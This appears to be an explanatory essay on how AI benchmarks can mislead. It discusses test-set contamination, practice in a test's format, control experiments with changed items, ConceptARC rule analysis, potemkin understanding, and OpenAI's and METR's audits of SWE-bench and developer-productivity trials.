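An auditor can avoid much of this by using items written after the model's training data ended. Zhang and colleagues report the best-known example, in which critics tried GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model solved all ten of the older problems and none of the more recent ones. A slight increase in difficulty would not produce such a steep drop, but ten problems is a small sample.

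Researchers can check whether newer problems are harder than older ones by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before either appeared. If that model also does worse on the newer problems, they are probably harder.

New test questions may end up in the next model's training data. Some builders therefore add questions regularly, but this costs money and makes it hard to compare scores across years. A new question may also be a rewording of an old one.

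A cutoff date does not prevent contamination if the model can search the web during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this as search-time contamination, in which an agent finds the questions and their answers online while working on them. Even if the model did not train on the test material, its score would still reflect its ability to search.

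Test items can also enter late in training, when developers reward a model for right answers. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that there was no standard way to compare methods for detecting this. The researchers built one by adding half of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition to the training data.

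### Copies in meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues call it soft contamination when a model trains on examples that match a test item in content but not in wording. For instance, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contain a differently written function that does the same thing.

They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the data from the main stage. A program first picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged which of these were true duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in a Codeforces benchmark.

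These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. With 100 pairs per item, that error rate alone would almost always produce at least one false match, so it matters that a stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge had accepted.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad, including training examples that pose a more general problem or supply the main idea for the test item. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so we would expect a large collection of code to include it. Most of the "duplicates" found for MBPP may be exercises that any programming student practises.

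In more informative experiments, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both that half and the half it had not trained on. Training on rewritten versions of the items worked as well as training on the exact items. Some of the gain may have come from the quality of the solutions, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written.

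They then tried a more realistic proportion of rewritten items, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewrites of each item in one half of the MuSR benchmark. Three small models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the rewritten items.

The dose may still be unrealistic for MuSR, because the researchers estimated it from duplicates of MBPP items and found no duplicates of MuSR items in the Olmo 3 data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

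Even so, the result undermines the mixture formula. If leaked items improve a model's answers to the rest of the test, they also inflate p, and excluding them from the score does not correct for the leak.

A model that improves on MuSR items it has not seen has learned something, but perhaps only about MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 on a benchmark of detective stories, where it did not improve. This is weak evidence, because its score was close to guessing both before and after training. When they repeated the experiment with MBPP, training on rewritten items raised the model's score on a different programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. For ZebraLogic, rewritten items hardly helped, and one kind made the model worse.

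### Practice in the test's format

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its items, much as a school can drill its pupils in exam technique. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much this affects comparisons between models. The study tested 56 models that had not yet had any conversational training on GSM-8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge in many subjects.

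Models from after November 2023 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM-8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM-8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones much less, so the lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

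They also reproduced the lead by giving the practice only to some of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM-8K. The difference disappeared again when all the models got the practice.

Another experiment showed that memorised items could not easily explain the MMLU result. Testers normally score ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of lettered options. Tested this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished.

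So the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions, and their higher MMLU scores were not good evidence that they knew more. The older models' low scores were also misleading, because some of them had knowledge they could not show in this format.

The GSM-8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as exam technique. The older models caught up after this training, so it can explain the newer models' lead, but the newer models may still have had the skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make claims only about comparisons between models and do not regard such training as cheating.

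### Whether practice counts against a skill

People also learn by practising. A learner driver rehearses the manoeuvres that the examiner will ask for, and a pupil who has solved 500 tap problems has become good at them. It would be strange to deny that the pupil can solve them just because they are familiar. If a skill is reliable success over a range of tasks, practising that whole range is a good way to acquire it.

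Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models on material like the test to training athletes at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. Similarly, the researchers propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

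Giving models equal practice on a test makes the comparison between them fair, but it does not show how well the highest-scoring model would do on other tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to train a model on every common task, and that such a model could be very useful even if it generalised poorly. They ask people who take this approach to say so, instead of presenting the scores as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

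Evaluators need to know something about a test-taker's past to decide which tasks are unfamiliar to it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) notes that psychologists who test animals consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus before crediting it with an ability. Outsiders don't have that history for most commercial models.

A more radical form of the objection is that a model trained on nearly everything has no unfamiliar tasks left, so it makes no sense to ask whether its skills transfer to them. Speaking of models that have trained on everything, especially in a field like mathematics, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in 2026, "I don't know how to talk about this notion of transfer."

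She also doubted that "everything" could be literally true. The word has some meaning for mathematics and code, where so much is online, but clearly not for everything to do with being human. Even in mathematics, she was not sure that all knowledge exists as text or video.

A model that knew every published technique would still meet new combinations of them. A thousand techniques can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and people have written worked examples for only a small fraction of these. Mitchell thinks current models are fairly good at joining ideas from different areas. New combinations are a fair test of more than memory, even if each part is familiar. Much ordinary work also depends on facts that nobody has published, such as how one office files its invoices, so a model could not have learned them by reading.

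## Changed questions and other control experiments

Testers who cannot see a model's training data can still change the test. If a model works out how long two taps take to fill a tub, they can alter the times or add a drain and see whether it still gets the right answer. Psychologists have used control experiments like this to study babies and animals for about a century, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from their methods.

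### Six principles from the study of babies and animals

Mitchell presented six principles in December 2025 in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, and explained them in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Each one guards against a common mistake:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified, and a model that writes fluent English may not resemble a person in other ways.
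2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. Otherwise a tester may credit the skill with a result that something else produced.
3. Test new variations of the items, in case the system can handle only the original ones.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers. Accuracy alone gives little idea of where it will fail next.
5. Separate performance from competence, since a score can overstate an ability or hide it.
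6. Study the errors and publish negative results. A record made up only of successes leaves out much of the evidence.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important and illustrates it with a long dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers reported that babies as young as six months prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a puppet show in which a circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one episode, and a square pushed it down in another. Given a choice between the two shapes, the babies almost always reached for the triangle.

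In 2012, a second group pointed out that the circle had bounced when it got to the top. They restaged the show with the bounce in different places. The babies' choices depended on which episode had the bouncing, and when both had it, the babies chose each shape about half the time. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new show might have made it harder to recognise what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper.

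The 2007 study had controls for several rival explanations, including that babies just prefer upward motion, but none for the bounce. A control experiment rules out only the explanations it was designed to test, which is one reason Mitchell wants other groups to repeat AI experiments.

### What a variant must keep and what it must change

A variant should require the same skill as the original item and be about equally hard, but remove whatever the rival explanation depends on. If a tester suspects that a model has memorised the answers, the variant needs a different answer. If the tester suspects a shortcut, the variant should remove the cue or make it point to a wrong option, as Niven and Kao did by reversing the claims in their arguments. The length, vocabulary and answer format should stay the same, because changing them could lower the score for an unrelated reason.

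Mitchell and Martha Lewis used variants to follow up a 2023 report that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy tests it was given. One test had questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In the variants, the question included a new alphabet, with either some letters reordered or symbols in place of letters.

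Suppose d and t swap places in the alphabet. Then abc changes to abt, because t comes after c, and pqrs should change to pqrd. The principle is the same, but a model that relies on having often seen "pqrst" will give the wrong answer. People solved the variants about as well as the original problems, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models that Lewis and Mitchell tested did substantially worse.

Without the human results, we could not tell whether the models lacked the skill or the new alphabets were just confusing. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% on the original items to 60% on the variants. If people's scores fall by the same amount, the variants are probably harder. If their scores fall only to 88%, extra difficulty is a much less likely explanation for the model's 30-point drop.

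People are an imperfect control, because a change that hardly affects them may lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the skill. The number of items also matters. A drop from 45 correct answers on 50 original items to 40 on 50 variants could easily be due to chance.

### The rules behind the answers

Chollet's ARC puzzles are variants in a sense, because each one is supposed to have a rule that the solver has not seen before. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

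A preliminary version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 88% on 100 of these puzzles at its highest setting. The estimated cost was nearly $5,000 per puzzle. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. The benchmark now has three versions, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page for one Chinese model. The 2026 contests use the second and third.

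The o3 result did not show whether the model solved the puzzles using the kind of abstract idea Chollet had in mind. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues investigated this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles. Each puzzle tests one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

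ConceptARC had been hard for earlier systems. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) cites scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an ARC contest, and 25% for GPT-4.

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit the examples.

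In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant wrote almost exactly that. Gemini instead removed the two smallest shapes and broke ties by colour number. (The text version of the puzzles represents each colour with an arbitrary number, such as 8 for light blue.) Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid.

In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the numbers that appeared least often and chose the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right answer, so a test of accuracy alone would have counted it as a success.

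With the text version, o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when it could run Python code. People solved 73% on their first attempts. The stated rule was unintended or wrong for about 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The gap between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind about 19% of the human successes, because those rules were missing or unclear. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and people given numbers might have found numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues accept this but point out that others had used scores on the text version to claim that models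 reason abstractly as people do.

The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall share of rules in each group was stable, so the results are a better guide to how often a model uses unintended rules than to how it solves any particular puzzle.

With pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they solved the puzzle. Even with Python, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still draw the wrong answer. Judging these models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well they grasp the concepts from text and underestimate how well they grasp them from pictures.

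### Ten tests of the same rule

Several rules can fit the same examples, as with the pictures of stars and moons, so an unintended rule is not necessarily bad. Whether the model's rule keeps working on new grids is a more practical question.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and any number of grids for each. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with three examples and ten test grids per puzzle. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial systems.

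The best of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63% of the test grids correctly. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. With one grid per puzzle, it would have received credit for many rules it could not apply consistently.

These results also show that the failures were not just random slips. If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles and at least one on nearly all of them. Instead, it applied some rules reliably and never got others right. On the remaining 70% of puzzles, it may have found only part of the rule, or it may have known the rule but made mistakes writing out the grid, since a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

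The researchers checked by hand that every puzzle had a consistent rule a solver could work out from the examples. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved all ten grids, so most of Qwen's failures were not due to impossible puzzles.

Large language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so contamination could account for some of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, the original usually shows the result of counting as a separate bar, while the new version draws it as coloured stripes over the grid. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the models' score on the original came from familiarity with it.

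### Defining a concept and using it

Another kind of control keeps the concept but changes the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly, but when they asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

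The researchers call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so an exam can catch all the usual misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

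In their notation, X is the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation f marks each member of X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. This need not be true of a model, because models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept in some other case. An exam designed for people is a poor test of such a model's understanding, although the score should still predict how the model will do on similar exam questions.

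To see how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write its own and edit existing ones.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
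|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | about 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | about 40% |

The two columns differ for recognition because a model could get half of those yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean no better than chance. A score of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27.5% of the answers wrong, not 55%.

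In a second experiment, models that answered an MMLU question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade their own answers. In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. The rate of disagreement was 0.62 on the doubled scale, or about 31% of the grades. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also make a mistake and fail to notice it. But some disagreements may be random slips, which are weak evidence that a model misunderstands the concept.

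A critic could object that a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people, since students can memorise one. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by simulating stricter tests, which required a correct definition and several correctly recognised examples. Models that passed these tests did only modestly better on later questions. However, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would meet that standard for only about 60% of concepts (0.95¹⁰).

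The more serious objection is that people might have failed these tasks too. The researchers respond with examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but a person who can define a concept in game theory might not always be able to construct a game that illustrates it. Human scores on the same tasks would show how much of the 40% error rate is peculiar to models. Without them, the study is good evidence that these models often misapplied concepts they could define, but weaker evidence that their misunderstandings were unlike any human's.

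### When the test is at fault

A model can also fail a variant because of a mistake in the test. The best-known such dispute concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models puzzles that a tester can make longer without changing the rules. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles reached a certain size, and the researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

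One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need seven moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

Critics replied that a length limit could cause such failures even in a model that knew the method. If each move takes five words, the solution for fifteen disks is more than 160,000 words long. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for a short computer program that prints the moves.

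Small error rates also compound over long answers. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing 32,767. Its score would fall towards zero as the stack grew, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

Critics also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, five pairs can get across but six cannot. The correct answer to the six-pair version, that it is impossible, would therefore score zero.

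These replies show that some of the failures were poor evidence that the models lacked the skill, but they don't show that the models could have solved the longer puzzles. The sensible response is to remove the faulty items and look at the remaining errors.

### Right once and right every time

Many benchmarks count a single success per item. Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) instead measures whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with changes to the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

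The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they passed every family when one success in several tries was enough. But when they had to get all four variants right "across repeated attempts", they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families, and the best model passed 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

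This fall might seem to show that the models only half understand some easy questions, but random slips could produce a similar one. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of slipping on any question, and one slip makes no difference to the chance of another. It will then get a whole series right with probability 0.97ᵏ, where k is the number of answers:

| Answers that must all be right | Chance of success |
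|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 16 | 61% |

If each family had four or five answers, random slips would explain most or all of the fall to about 86%. If each had sixteen (four attempts at each of the four variants), random slips would cause a much bigger fall than Kelly and colleagues observed. The errors would then have to be concentrated in relatively few families, which would suggest that the models find particular kinds of question difficult.

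Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to problems with visual perception, such as miscounting objects, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. This suggests that the models have trouble seeing some details, which is different from not understanding counting.

The sample of easy questions is also biased toward ones that models get wrong, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They describe the questions as ones that most people can answer, but a person who had to answer every variant repeatedly would also make mistakes sometimes, so a fair comparison would hold people to the same standard of consistency.

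Random slips also matter to anyone who wants to rely on a model. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 23-step job without an error slightly less than half the time. The strict score is therefore useful evidence of reliability, even if it is weak evidence of understanding.

### Looking inside the model

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. They can also study the calculations inside the model, as they do in the field of mechanistic interpretability. This can help when two methods would give the same answers on every item tested.

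In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a fairly rough estimate was enough to identify the answer as 95.

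The model neither recalled a stored answer to the whole sum nor used the method children learn at school. On the view that a skill is reliable success, the model can add if its method works for every sum in the range. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

That mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the ConceptARC rules, which are also a model's own account of its method. Beger and colleagues found that the model's output grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, whether or not the grid was correct. The rules are therefore useful evidence, but a model can state a rule that matches its answer without having used that rule to produce it. Mitchell's essay treats stated rules as only a first approximation to an explanation.

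Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B as it worked on their new puzzles. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers after the model had read a puzzle's three examples, then averaged them over eight different sets of examples to reduce the influence of particular grids.

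They then checked whether puzzles that involve the same action, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar internal activity in the model. By chance, a puzzle would be closer to one with the same action than to one with a different action 50% of the time. The figure was about 62% in the early layers and 73% in a later layer. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5% in that later layer. The model's internal activity therefore reflected the action a puzzle required more than the concept the puzzle was designed to test.

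Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar-looking grids. The figure for actions fell by less than two points, to 71.6%. Visible features of the grids, such as size and colours, gave only 60% by themselves. The model had apparently picked up something about the actions beyond these features.

This does not prove that the model uses that information to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that researchers change the internal numbers to resemble those for another action, then see whether the answer changes to match. That would be a control experiment like Pfungst's, but inside the model.

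Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she hopes this kind of research will eventually show what mistakes a system is likely to make and how to fix them. She doesn't think anyone has worked out the right way to do it yet. Even a complete account of how a model adds 36 and 59 wouldn't show whether it adds seven-digit numbers the same way, so a tester would still have to test it on some.

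## Programming tests

A computer program can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. A benchmark therefore tests each program on only a sample of them, and a faulty program gets full credit if none of those inputs reveals its mistakes.

### A wrong program that passes

Take the earlier item that asks for the second-largest value in a list of whole numbers, counting repeated numbers once. Here is an attempt in the programming language Python:

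```
def second_largest(numbers):
    largest, second = max(numbers), 0
    for n in numbers:
        if second < n < largest: second = n
    return second
```

The program finds the largest number and sets its answer, called "second", to 0. It then goes through the list, replacing its answer with any number that is higher than the current answer but lower than the largest.

| List | Right answer | Program's answer |
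|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 9, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 30, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 7, 1, 7, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −5, −2, −9 | −5 | 0 |

A tester who wrote only the first three tests would pass this program. Another thousand lists of positive numbers would not reveal the error, because the program fails only when the right answer is negative. To find the error, the tester has to think of trying negative numbers.

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, was for some time the standard test of this kind. The model writes short Python functions, and each is run on a small set of tests. EvalPlus later added many more tests to the same problems, and some programs that had passed now failed. The original scores were therefore somewhat too high, whether or not the models had seen the problems before.

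### Tasks from real projects

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where anyone can read a public project's code and suggest improvements. A user reports a problem, called an issue, and a developer submits a fix, called a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the fix into the project's code.

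OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark turns this history into a test. The model gets the text of an issue that developers have already fixed and the project's code from before the fix. It writes its own change without seeing the tests. The marking program then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the model has fixed the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The model fails the task if any test in either set fails.

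In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, allows usernames to end with an invisible line break. The original fix replaced the symbol that marks the end of the pattern used to check usernames.

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks come from Django and 386 from SymPy, an algebra program, so more than half come from just two projects. A high score is better evidence that a model can fix reported bugs in well-known Python projects than that it can do software engineering in general.

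Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500. Companies then routinely reported their models' scores on this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified.

### Faults in the tests

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

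The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task from the pylint project, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions. A model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for things the model was not asked to do. One SymPy task describes a single problem, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% have various other faults.

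The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may contain more faults. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A model that scored 80.9% might then be close to the test's limit, even though it appeared to fail about one task in five.

### Models that remembered the fixes

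GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, nonetheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model had information about later versions of Django that the task did not supply.

An unfair test normally makes a score too low. This one also favored a model that had memorized the original fix, because any other model would have had to guess the name of the setting.

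OpenAI then tested more widely for such memorization by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix for the Django username problem when prompted with only the task's ID.

GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more controlled procedure. Human experts reveal an issue to a model one piece at a time, without any of the project's code. After each piece, they check whether the model has supplied task-specific details that they had not revealed.

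A model that passes by remembering an old fix has done something that would not help a maintainer with a new issue, because nobody has written a fix for it yet. Knowing a project well is still part of a programmer's skill, and a Django expert would also remember much of Django's code.

OpenAI published examples of contamination without saying how many tasks each model could remember, so its audit does not show how much memory added to the scores. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. This conclusion is reasonable for a gain of a few points near the top, which either memory or a lucky guess about a name could produce. The audit is much weaker evidence about the large gains of earlier years.

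OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had a commercial interest, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But anyone can check the faults in the tests, and some of the clearest evidence of contamination came from OpenAI's own model.

### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

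An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

If that estimate is right and 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. The best score is 80.3%, so at least 10 percentage points of it would have come from broken tasks.

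Some of those points may be undeserved. The engineers found that weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. But a model can also pass an unfairly strict test by writing a good fix that happens to use the name the test requires. The audit shows that the score is unreliable in both directions, but not what a corrected score would be.

### What maintainers would accept

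A project can refuse a change even if it passes fair tests. To see how often this happens, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes, and said whether they would merge each one. They were not told which changes came from people.

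The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Evidently, reviewers disagree or standards change. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' results by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The five models each attempted all 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 changes passed the tests. METR's unadjusted averages imply that the maintainers would have merged about 100 of those 265, or 38%. The adjustment, dividing by 0.68, raises this to about 55%, so maintainers would still reject nearly half of the changes that had passed.

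Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. This matters to the people who maintain the code, but it doesn't mean the model failed to fix the issue. In other cases, the maintainers said the change did not solve the problem or broke other code, which are mistakes the tests should ideally have caught.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

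METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes, across 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, not whether it had. A task with an unfair test can still receive a bad solution. METR's sample was also small. If the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for 10% of such issues, a sample of 27 would contain one case or none about a quarter of the time.

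### Trials of developer speed

If models can program, they should save programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, so that the two groups of tasks would be about equally hard on average.

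The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval: about 2% to about 40%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The result surprised METR, which ran the trial, partly because the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But the trial measured how people worked with a model on projects they knew extremely well. An expert can lose time explaining a task to a capable assistant and checking its work. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the models could not program, and much better evidence that people who use AI can misjudge how much it helps them.

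METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) says the trial's data give "an unreliable signal". According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), the main difficulty was that developers had come to depend on AI and were unwilling to work without it.

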